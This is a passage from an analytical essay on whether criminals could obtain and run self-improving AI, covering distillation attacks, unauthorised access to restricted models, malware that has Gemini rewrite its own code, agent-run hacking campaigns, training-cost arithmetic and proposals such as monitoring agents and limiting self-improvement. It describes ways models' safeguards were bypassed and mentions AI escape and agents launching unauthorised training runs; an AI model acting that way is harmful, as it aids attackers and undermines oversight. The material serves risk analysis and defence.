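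The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a far larger scale. Its statement, *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), describes over 16 million interactions with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation deserves some caution because Anthropic was describing its competitors and used the episode to argue for export controls it already supported.

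None of this was the work of ordinary criminals. Google traced the attempts it found to private companies and researchers around the world, and in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. The expense probably deters them. A distiller still needs a model to start from, compute and people who know how to train it, and the resulting model has only some of the original's abilities.

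However, criminals could benefit later if the company that distils a model publishes the result. Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that releasing them openly would multiply the risk. Distillation can also shorten the lag between open and closed models, though none of these figures shows by how much.

Anthropic's defences against distillation are incomplete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills. To make its answers less useful for training, Anthropic replaces some of the model's visible working with shorter paraphrases. When it trained other models on the altered transcripts as a test, they gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.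 In August the full set of defences applied to only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic described their resistance to deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust". By September it had disclosed a distillation case involving its most capable class of models, the only misuse case in its latest threat report to involve that class, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

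### Rented and hijacked access

The cheapest option for criminals is to use a model that runs on its owner's computers. Anyone with an account can rent a commercial model, and some people resell access to criminals. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, actually ran on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

Restricted models are harder to reach, but outsiders gained access to one in April 2026. Anthropic had announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a limited number of companies because of the model's hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s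 Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that a group of users got access to the model by guessing where it was located. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises Anthropic's later, different account of what appears to be the same incident. In that account, contractors at firms that label training data used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a digital key, which gave them access to several models. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of finding out, and it says that nobody accessed the weights.

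A great advantage of hosted models is that the owner can withdraw them. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Nobody could have done that to a published or stolen model. But a company can only cut off access that it knows about. Anthropic has caught intruders using customers' hijacked accounts to attack those same customers, in several cases only by comparing many requests over time.

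Even when a company restricts access to a system, it may have to trust many people. For nearly a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's automatic filter against biological weapons work did not block requests from the outside firms that supply human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those firms, had some 133 million exchanges with its models in that time. The same fault stopped the filter from recording what it would have flagged. A later review of the saved transcripts found no worrying misuse.

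People who rent access to a model can't copy or retrain its weights, but a self-improvement loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's doesn't require either. A renter could run such a loop until the model's owner noticed and closed the account. They would still have the improved software and could use it with another model.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become more tempting as it checks customers more closely and makes distillation harder, because stolen weights would be one of the few remaining ways to use its models without safeguards. The temptation also depends on how good the free alternatives are. If an open model is nearly as good, few criminals will go to the trouble of stealing weights, but the reward for theft grows as open models fall further behind.

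## What criminals do with AI now

Criminals rarely need to steal a leading model, because they can download a good one or rent a better one. Their use of these models so far is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 4, that criminals can run a self-improving system and keep it improving. Many accounts of AI-assisted hacking mix criminals with groups that work for governments. Government hackers usually have more money and more skilled staff, so their successes show that an attack is technically possible but not that a gang could carry it out.

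Criminals and state-linked groups are sometimes hard to separate. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (April 2026), an assessment of online crime in the European Union, reported that state-linked groups were increasingly using criminal networks as proxies for disruptive attacks. In several of the most striking cases, nobody has publicly established which kind of group was responsible.

### Everyday use in fraud

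According to Europol, fraud is the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or code, is now a routine part of it. Fraudsters use it to tailor their stories to each victim, impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, help write code, and produce scripts for the staff of fraudulent call centres. Some groups have voice chatbots make the first calls and pass the most promising victims to a person.

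Criminals also adapt models for their own purposes. Sellers on the dark web, where users can hide their identities, offer models without the usual safeguards. Some criminals supply a model with malware samples or guides to fraud. This makes its answers more useful for crime, but a person still chooses what the model learns from. Many fraudsters skip this step and use prompts that get around a public model's safeguards.

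Europol is more cautious about agents. Describing what police were seeing, it calls systems that can plan and carry out an operation by themselves "a developing driver for crime". In the same assessment, it predicts that criminals will use agents to automate parts of their work, raising the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". Both statements are milder than Europol's suggestion a year earlier that AI might one day control entire criminal networks.

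Much of the scale of online fraud comes from technology cruder than AI. In October 2025 police arrested a group of Latvians who ran at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud. Europol says most online fraud depends on such SIM farms. AI can write messages in bulk, but fraudsters still need accounts to send them from, and police can seize the equipment used to create those accounts.

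### A program that rewrites its own code

Google's reports are the best source on how hackers' use of AI has changed, because the company investigates break-ins and can see some of the misuse of its Gemini models. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first malicious programs it had found that query a language model while they run. APT28, a Russian government group, used one of them, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program queried a hosted copy of the open-weight model Qwen to get the commands it needed to collect documents.

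Another of these programs, PROMPTFLUX, comes closer to the popular picture of a self-improving criminal tool. It was designed to get new code from Gemini that antivirus software would not recognise. One version prompted the model to rewrite the whole program every hour, including the instructions for requesting the next rewrite. Google called this "a recursive cycle of mutation". Google could not identify the author, but the file names resembled those used by criminals who are after money.

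PROMPTFLUX changes without learning. In terms of the update rule given earlier, Gemini proposes a new version and the program adopts it, but no evaluator checks whether the new version hides better than the old one. If antivirus software had a 5% chance of catching each hourly version, a copy would have about a 29% chance of lasting a day (0.95²⁴). A copy that survived would have the same chance of lasting the next day, whereas a program that learned from its experience would improve its odds.

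If PROMPTFLUX spread widely, antivirus software could accidentally act as the evaluator by removing the versions it recognised and leaving the others to be rewritten again. That would be a crude improvement loop, although a rewrite might also discard whatever had kept a version hidden. PROMPTFLUX did not reach that stage. Its author had switched off the self-rewriting function in one version and had limited how often the program could contact Gemini. Google found that the program could not yet break into a victim's device or network.

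PROMPTFLUX also depended on Google, the company most able to stop it. It sent its requests to the latest stable release of one of the Gemini models, so its rewrites might have got better whenever Google improved that model. Google could also take that benefit away. It disabled the assets behind the program and strengthened Gemini's defences against such requests. A copy that loses access to Gemini can keep running in its current form, but it can't rewrite itself again.

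Later tools are harder to cut off. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed in May 2026, uses Gemini to interpret a phone's screen and decide what to do next. Its operators can send it a new key to the model without reinstalling it, so blocking one key is not enough to stop it. A program that runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers, as the Toronto researchers' prototype worm does, needs no company's permission to use the model.

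### The first AI-assisted zero-day

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was mainly helping hackers do their existing work faster. Over the last three months of 2025, they had used it to research targets, deceive people and develop malware.

In the May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's makers don't know about, so no repair exists when attackers first use it. The criminals were well-known groups planning a mass attack. Their exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

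The evidence that AI was involved comes from the code, which had the tidy layout of a programming textbook, many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals both find the flaw and exploit it. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the program. Google argues that AI helped find the flaw because it was a mistake in the software's logic, a type that language models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools tend to miss.

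Government-backed groups were doing similar work on a larger scale. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thought managing so many exploits would have been impractical without AI.

### Agents in live attacks

By September, criminals were using agents to carry out whole parts of an operation. CyberInsider, a security news site, describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a financially motivated hacker took over an organisation's cloud computers and ran agents there. The agents followed the hacker's written instructions to scan for weaknesses, and they handled errors and collected login details without constant supervision. The hacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

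Google saw the agents in this case use only known hacking techniques, but with notable speed and independence. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) notes that the agents worked under human direction and that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. A China-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that could study a target and choose its own actions, but had not succeeded.

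The September report is also relevant to premise 3. According to eSecurity Planet, Google had investigated extortion cases in which thieves took companies' proprietary AI models, source code and research. The stolen models were valuable even if the thieves couldn't run them, because the owners might pay.

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that hackers had crossed "a significant threshold". It had found a system it called exploit_agent on a server the operator had left exposed. The system combined several language models, some rented and some running locally. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the system continuously examined updates to popular web software, identified the flaws they fixed and wrote exploits for those flaws. It then automatically attacked computers that lacked the updates.

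The server held data stolen from victims, who seemed to be mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not disclosed how many organisations the system broke into, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. Matthews calls the people using such systems criminals, but Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google named neither a group nor a state and identified the operators' language from Russian comments in the code. The server also held tools for removing rival hackers' software, which suggests competition over victims but doesn't establish who the operator was.

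The same report covered other attacks by hackers Google did not publicly identify. One hacker used an open-source system of agents while breaking into a target in the American aerospace industry. Another used a customised system to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. In late August, hackers exploited two flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. Four days after the flaws became public, a separate campaign began that eventually hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that the security company GreyNoise believes its operators used language models to build their exploits. That is the largest victim count in these cases, but it doesn't show how many victims would have escaped if the hackers had worked without AI.

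### What Stage 5 means

Google uses numbered stages to describe how much of an attack AI carries out. Its September report described a progression from simple prompting to AI-assisted automation to operations that agents conduct. In November, Google judged that the threat had reached Stage 5, in which AI models carry out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved, according to Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*.

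The headlines about exploit_agent emphasised that it ran with no human in the loop. That is compatible with it having a human operator if the headlines refer only to the steps between a software update and a break-in. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, uses roughly that definition in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). Vanderlee says the hackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. But somebody still had to set up the system, and a comment in its settings showed where to enter the keys to the models.

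Stage 5 therefore describes how much work people hand over, which corresponds to loop closure, one of the three dimensions of self-improvement discussed earlier. We can infer little from it about persistence or what the system can change. A Stage 5 agent could carry out a thousand attacks without getting any better at them.

### Victims and the share of work done by AI

The companies that run AI models can see attempted crimes that never reach a victim. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. The agent helped break into networks, choose which data to take and write the ransom notes, so one person could do work that might once have needed a team. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

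The best-known figure for AI's share of an attack comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), in which Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had done 80–90% of the work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each attack. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate for a state-sponsored operation, and it would be a mistake to apply it to criminals.

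OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had shut down more than 40 networks since February 2024, some criminal and some linked to governments. Most had added AI to familiar methods to work faster, and OpenAI saw no sign that its models had given them new kinds of attack. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them.

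These reports predate the agents of late 2026, so they probably understate what criminals can now do. But more recent evidence suggests that criminals were not yet making much use of the best models. In Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, the only misuse case involving the company's most capable class of models was the distillation case mentioned earlier.

AI companies see only how their own models are used, and they may miss criminals who divide their requests among several accounts. Matthews reports that hackers have also run AI systems on businesses' cloud accounts, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. In the worst cases, the total reached $1 million.

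### Whether any of these tools improves itself

None of the tools in these reports is known to improve itself in the full sense, but several change over time. The table shows how they change and who was responsible.

| Tool or operation | Who was responsible | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Unknown, probably seeking money | Its code, with no test of whether the change helped |
| Credential theft in under six hours | A financially motivated hacker | The agents' handling of errors during the operation |
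| exploit_agent | Unknown Russian speakers | The flaws it could attack, as new updates appeared |
| Recon, a system for gathering and checking stolen credentials | Unknown | Its stored notes and its collection of credentials |
| APT45's prompts | A North Korean group | The group's collection of tested exploits |

The credential-stealing agents improved only within a single operation. They could get past an error and continue, but the published accounts don't indicate that the solution made the next operation easier. exploit_agent gained new exploits as software makers published updates, but its method of making exploits stayed the same unless somebody replaced one of its models.

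Recon is the strongest candidate for lasting improvement. According to CyberInsider, Google found it on another exposed server, with files for storing knowledge and memories, and it later appeared as a finished tool that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen credentials and other secrets. A person might have written the stored material as background information. Even if the agent wrote it, Recon would only be adapting persistently, as ordinary coding agents do when they keep notes on successful strategies.

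APT45's work comes closest to a complete improvement loop, since someone proposes an exploit, tests it and can keep it if it works. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw hackers trying out agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them. In both cases people ran the process, and the exploits improved while the models and the testing procedure stayed the same.

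The published cases may be misleading. Google found exploit_agent and Recon because their operators had left servers exposed, so careless groups are overrepresented. A group quietly training its own model would leave fewer traces than one attacking thousands of websites. Still, criminals can get better tools more easily by waiting for the next model and switching to it. PROMPTFLUX automated the switch by requesting the latest version of Gemini.

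### How much has changed

Even Google's most alarming report supports a sceptical reading. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", Matthews reports. The attackers' autonomous tools often leave recognisable traces, and some of the exploits don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most were useless and probably AI-generated, according to Otto.

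Hackers can do more harm with a known software flaw if they exploit it sooner. Suppose that each week, owners patch half of the machines that still have the flaw. An exploit ready after four weeks would work on about 6% of the machines that originally had it, while one ready after a day would work on about 91%. AI can also help the owners, but a patch protects a machine only once somebody has installed it.

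By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had come to light in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks these flaws, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). If that share has held constant, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

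Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. August could be an exception, and the count includes attacks by governments as well as criminals. It also doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

Studies of criminal forums suggest that ordinary offenders took up AI slowly. In *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* (January 2025), the security company Sophos returned to forums it had first examined in 2023 and found only a slight shift. Many members remained sceptical, and those who used AI mostly used it for routine jobs such as writing spam. Most of the tools described here did not exist at the time of the study. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group thought the underground market for AI tools had matured,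 with free versions that carried advertising and paid subscriptions with more features. But sellers' advertisements are poor evidence of how many criminals buy the tools or find them useful.

Many of these sources, including Sophos, GreyNoise and VulnCheck, also sell security products or services. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) paired the November warning with an advertisement for Google's own AI defences. Mancini quotes Hultquist as saying that defenders "will have to embrace agentic defense". Europol sells nothing, but it uses its assessment to ask for more investment in AI for the police and easier access to data. The findings may still be true, but the less alarming ones, such as Google's statement that PROMPTFLUX could not break into anything, are more credible because they don't help to sell a product.

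Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks government hackers still have an edge in long, sophisticated operations against chosen targets. He told Information Age that AI makes jobs that once required an expert cheaper for smaller criminal groups. A ransomware gang can benefit from this without a self-improving system or anyone who knows how to build one.

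## Whether criminals could run self-improvement, and how much one group could do

The criminals in these cases used models that other people had improved, but premise 4 requires criminals to do the improving themselves. A group with its own copy of a model could use it as it is, adapt it to a particular crime, or keep improving its general abilities, as its makers would have done. Only the last of these would give the group a tool that gets steadily better at everything.

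### What each use would take

The table gives rough requirements. The costs assume that an H100, the chip TasteVal ran on, rents for $3 an hour. That is a round figure for illustration, and real prices vary.

| Activity | Compute | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a small open-weight model | One graphics chip | Installing software | Hours |
| Using one terabyte of stolen weights | At least 13 H100s, about $28,000 a month | Running a large model across several machines | Days or weeks |
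| Adapting a small model to one crime | From one H100 for 40 hours to eight for a week, about $120 to $4,000 | Preparing training data and checking the results | Days or weeks |
| Improving the software around a model | About $22,000, the cost of one Darwin Gödel Machine run | Writing automatic tests | About two weeks |
| Improving a leading model in general | Thousands of chips at least | A research team, or AI that can replace one | Months or years |

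An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thieves would need 13 of them just to load a terabyte of weights, unless they compressed the model and accepted some loss of quality. A successful gang could afford to rent that many. One ransom of $500,000, the size of some demands Anthropic reported in 2025, would cover the rent for about 18 months.

Adapting a small model is cheaper still, and a gang could do it repeatedly. It would work best for hacking, where a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. That would be real self-improvement in a narrow field, and a skilled criminal group could afford it.

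General improvement is much harder to afford. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in November. In the worst case of hijacked cloud computing described earlier, the fraudulent charges came to $1 million, enough to pay for about 1,000 H100s for two weeks. An experiment that used the whole data centre for a day would take those 1,000 chips about four years. Most experiments need only a fraction of that, so a gang could do some research, but far less than the company it had robbed.

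Small groups sometimes find better training methods. METR (2026) analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors submitted 77 records. Renting the eight chips costs $24 an hour at the assumed rate. However, the contest model has only 124 million weights, and METR warns that what matters is likely to be very different for models with more than 100 billion. In July, METR (2026) thought it plausible that AI agents could solve many "textbook" training problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

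### How far AI replaces skill

Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle to the routine parts of this work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes an informal trial. As an ordinary user, Conitzer used a single prompt to ask an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The prompt gave no real detail about how to proceed, but the AI did the whole job. When Conitzer then asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success.

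The new model was still far less capable than the AI that built it. Conitzer attributes this to scale, because the AI had little computing power, and suggests that the importance of scale may reassure people who don't want ordinary users training very capable models. This was one person's quick test, and Conitzer did not measure how much the improvements helped. It is good evidence that AI can carry out the steps of training a model, but weak evidence that it can discover better methods. A gang with hijacked cloud accounts could ask an AI to do the same thing with many more chips, though still far fewer than a leading company has.

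A more rigorous test of whether AI can replace skill comes from biology, where people most fear mass harm by a small group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the procedures.

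Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help more with single steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which are hard for novices to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

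The trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit, even from the models of 2025. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is even weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, which a criminal would have to arrange.

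The result also doesn't transfer easily to premise 4. More than half of each group grew cells, but few people assembled the DNA or produced the virus, and both of those tasks involved physical laboratory work. Training a model happens entirely on computers, where an AI agent can do the work itself, as Conitzer found. The trial is therefore more relevant to premise 5, since it suggests that a group with AI advice could still fail at the laboratory work its plan required.

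### How fast the cost is falling

Criminals would not need a leading company's budget if the compute required kept shrinking. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

They write the relationship as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). The function fₕ gives the number of computing operations that spending, i, buys, which depends on chip prices. The function fₐ gives the level of performance, p, that those operations produce, which depends on the quality of the algorithms. When either function improves, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the best-funded developers stay ahead (the performance effect).

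If a capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost about $1.2 million after four years, which a rich criminal group could pay. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, the cost of a leading training run would rise from $100 million to $15 billion over the same four years, about 12,000 times what the criminal group would be spending.

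Threefold is near the low end of the estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about 10, from a handful of estimates that ranged from 2 to 400, and called the method "quite unreliable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only about 1.6 when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly others reproduce a capability after someone first reaches it. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* narrowed the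 published range only to between 3 and 60.

| Annual fall in compute | Estimate | Cost of the $100 million capability after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | About $15 million |
| 3-fold | The example above | About $1.2 million |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | $10,000 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | About $8 |

These costs assume that chip prices stay the same, but Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, the cost in the threefold example would fall from $1.2 million to about $250,000. The fastest rates probably can't last for four years, because they imply an $8 version of a leading model, which is hard to believe.

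A gang might also gain less than the average from algorithmic progress. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including the outputs of stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Other gains increase with scale, so a criminal group running small training runs would benefit less from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an imaginary method that makes a small training run twice as efficient and an enormous one a thousand times as efficient.

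Criminals can download good models for free, so falling training costs help them more with improving a model than with obtaining one. Lower costs matter most for abilities that have a ceiling. Once a cloned voice fools nearly everyone, a company gains little from a better one, and Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up in such cases.

### What criminals would want it for

General self-improvement is a poor investment for criminals who want money. A fraudster gains nothing from a model that gets better at chemistry or pure mathematics, and a better general model will probably be available to download within months. Mass destruction would hurt their income even more, because it harms the people they take money from and gives every government a reason to hunt them down. A gang might still want to be able to threaten a catastrophe for extortion, without intending to cause one,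 and any gang could cause one by accident.

A few groups have wanted destruction for its own sake. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the examples of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Both tried and failed to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had a nuclear weapon.

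Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the materials, and among millions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies greatly strengthen policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade, or something equally bad. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

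A technology can be harder to use and still threaten civilisation if a single use does more harm. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build a weapon. Bostrom thinks civilisation might cope if the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, but if it is a germ that could kill billions from a single release, somebody would probably succeed within a few years.

A stolen self-improving system would belong in the dangerous category only if a small group could both keep improving it and turn its abilities into harm on that scale. In 2026 no known gang could get the compute needed for general improvement, and the laboratory trial is some evidence that turning a system's abilities into such harm was also difficult. Both barriers could weaken. A system that did the work of a research team would remove most of the need for skill, and cheaper training would lower the cost.

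### The arithmetic of many holders

Even if almost everyone who has a dangerous system would never misuse it, the risk grows with the number of holders. If each of n holders has a probability p of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 1% with ten holders, 9.5% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a yearly version of this calculation. If each of E holders has a probability P of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that one has happened reaches 50% after about 0.7/(E × P) years. For a thousand holders at 0.1% a year, that is a little over eight months.

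The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody has measured. Sotos cites earlier work that assumed a probability of one in ten million per person per year. At that rate, a thousand holders would take about 7,000 years to reach a 50% chance.

The formula also assumes that the holders are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single defence, such as a software patch, stops all of them, and a 50% chance that it fails and each has a 0.2% probability of doing harm. The average probability per holder is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one misuse among a thousand holders falls from 63% to 43%. Misuses are also more likely to happen together, because if the defence fails for one holder it fails for all. Copycats have a similar effect, since they make further attacks more likely after the first without making the first more likely.

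Holders also differ in their motives. If ten ideologues among the thousand each had a 10% probability of misuse and the other 990 had none, the average would again be 0.1% and the total risk would be about 65%, close to the original figure. But all of the risk would come from those ten, so keeping the system from them would eliminate it, and keeping the system from 500 of the others would not reduce it.

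The assumption of equal means is the least realistic. Sotos counts only holders who can both make a weapon and deliver it. If 50 of the thousand had enough compute and skill to do serious harm, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 5%. A count of people who have downloaded or stolen a model can therefore greatly overstate the danger. But as costs fall, more of these people become able to do serious harm without stealing anything else.

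### Whether defenders can keep up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that defenders can use the same AI tools as people who misuse them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a technology.

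There is a good case that defenders can gain more than attackers in computer security. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, using a better model than any criminal has. Pilz and colleagues argue more generally that, because of the performance effect, the best-funded developers usually discover a dangerous ability first and can use the time before it spreads to prepare defences. The US National Academies add that defenders can see their entire networks, an advantage attackers can't easily copy.

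But many organisations are slow to install defences. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% applied software patches at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared interrupting their operations. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a forum post about AI and security, says that small organisations, local governments and volunteer programmers may not get the defensive tools at all. A gang with an improving hacking system could seriously harm such targets while banks and large technology companies stayed fairly safe.

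That would still fall well short of the extreme form of premise 5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to catastrophe into four steps: somebody causes harm, the harm spreads widely, efforts to stop it fail, and society is unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The NotPetya worm caused widespread harm, but its victims rebuilt their systems. Recovering from a self-improving attacker might be harder, but nobody has yet shown that a criminal group could run one on the compute it could buy or steal, against defenders with more chips and better models.

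Better AI may help defenders least in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. Health services would also have to detect the outbreak and identify its cause, and someone would have to test a treatment, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease had spread too far.

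## Proposals to prevent the spread

Defenders would have more time to prepare if companies built self-improving systems more slowly, guarded them better or gave fewer people access to them. These proposals address different parts of the fear, so a measure that stops thieves may do nothing to stop a program from escaping by itself.

| Proposal | Premise it attacks | Effect on theft | Effect on escape |
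|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or pause self-improvement | 1 | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to escape |
| Monitor AI agents inside the company | 2 | Little | Makes it harder |
| Secure the weights | 2 and 3 | Makes it harder | Makes it harder, if the security also works against the model |
| Vet customers | 3 | None | None |
| Keep weights unpublished | 3 | None | None |
| Cut off compute | 4 | Limits what thieves can do with a copy | Works only on machines whose owners cooperate |
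| Patch software, report incidents, strengthen the police | 5 | Reduces the harm afterwards | Reduces the harm afterwards |

Vetting customers and keeping weights unpublished address rental and publication, the main ways criminals have obtained models so far, but not theft or escape. Laws and treaties could make any of these measures compulsory.

### Limiting self-improvement

The most direct proposal is to stop companies from building such a system. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would make that approval meaningful. Conitzer compares the problem to a bail hearing in which a program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar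 setting, engineers may find it even harder to reject a very capable AI's argument that its successor is safe.

Clymer and colleagues' own proposal is more modest. They treat automated research as a real possibility in the near future and ask what developers should have ready before it arrives. Their recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, campaign groups and government. By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, the company should:

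- thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and why it believes they are safe
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its compute, for instance by starting a training run that nobody authorised

By the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, it should also:

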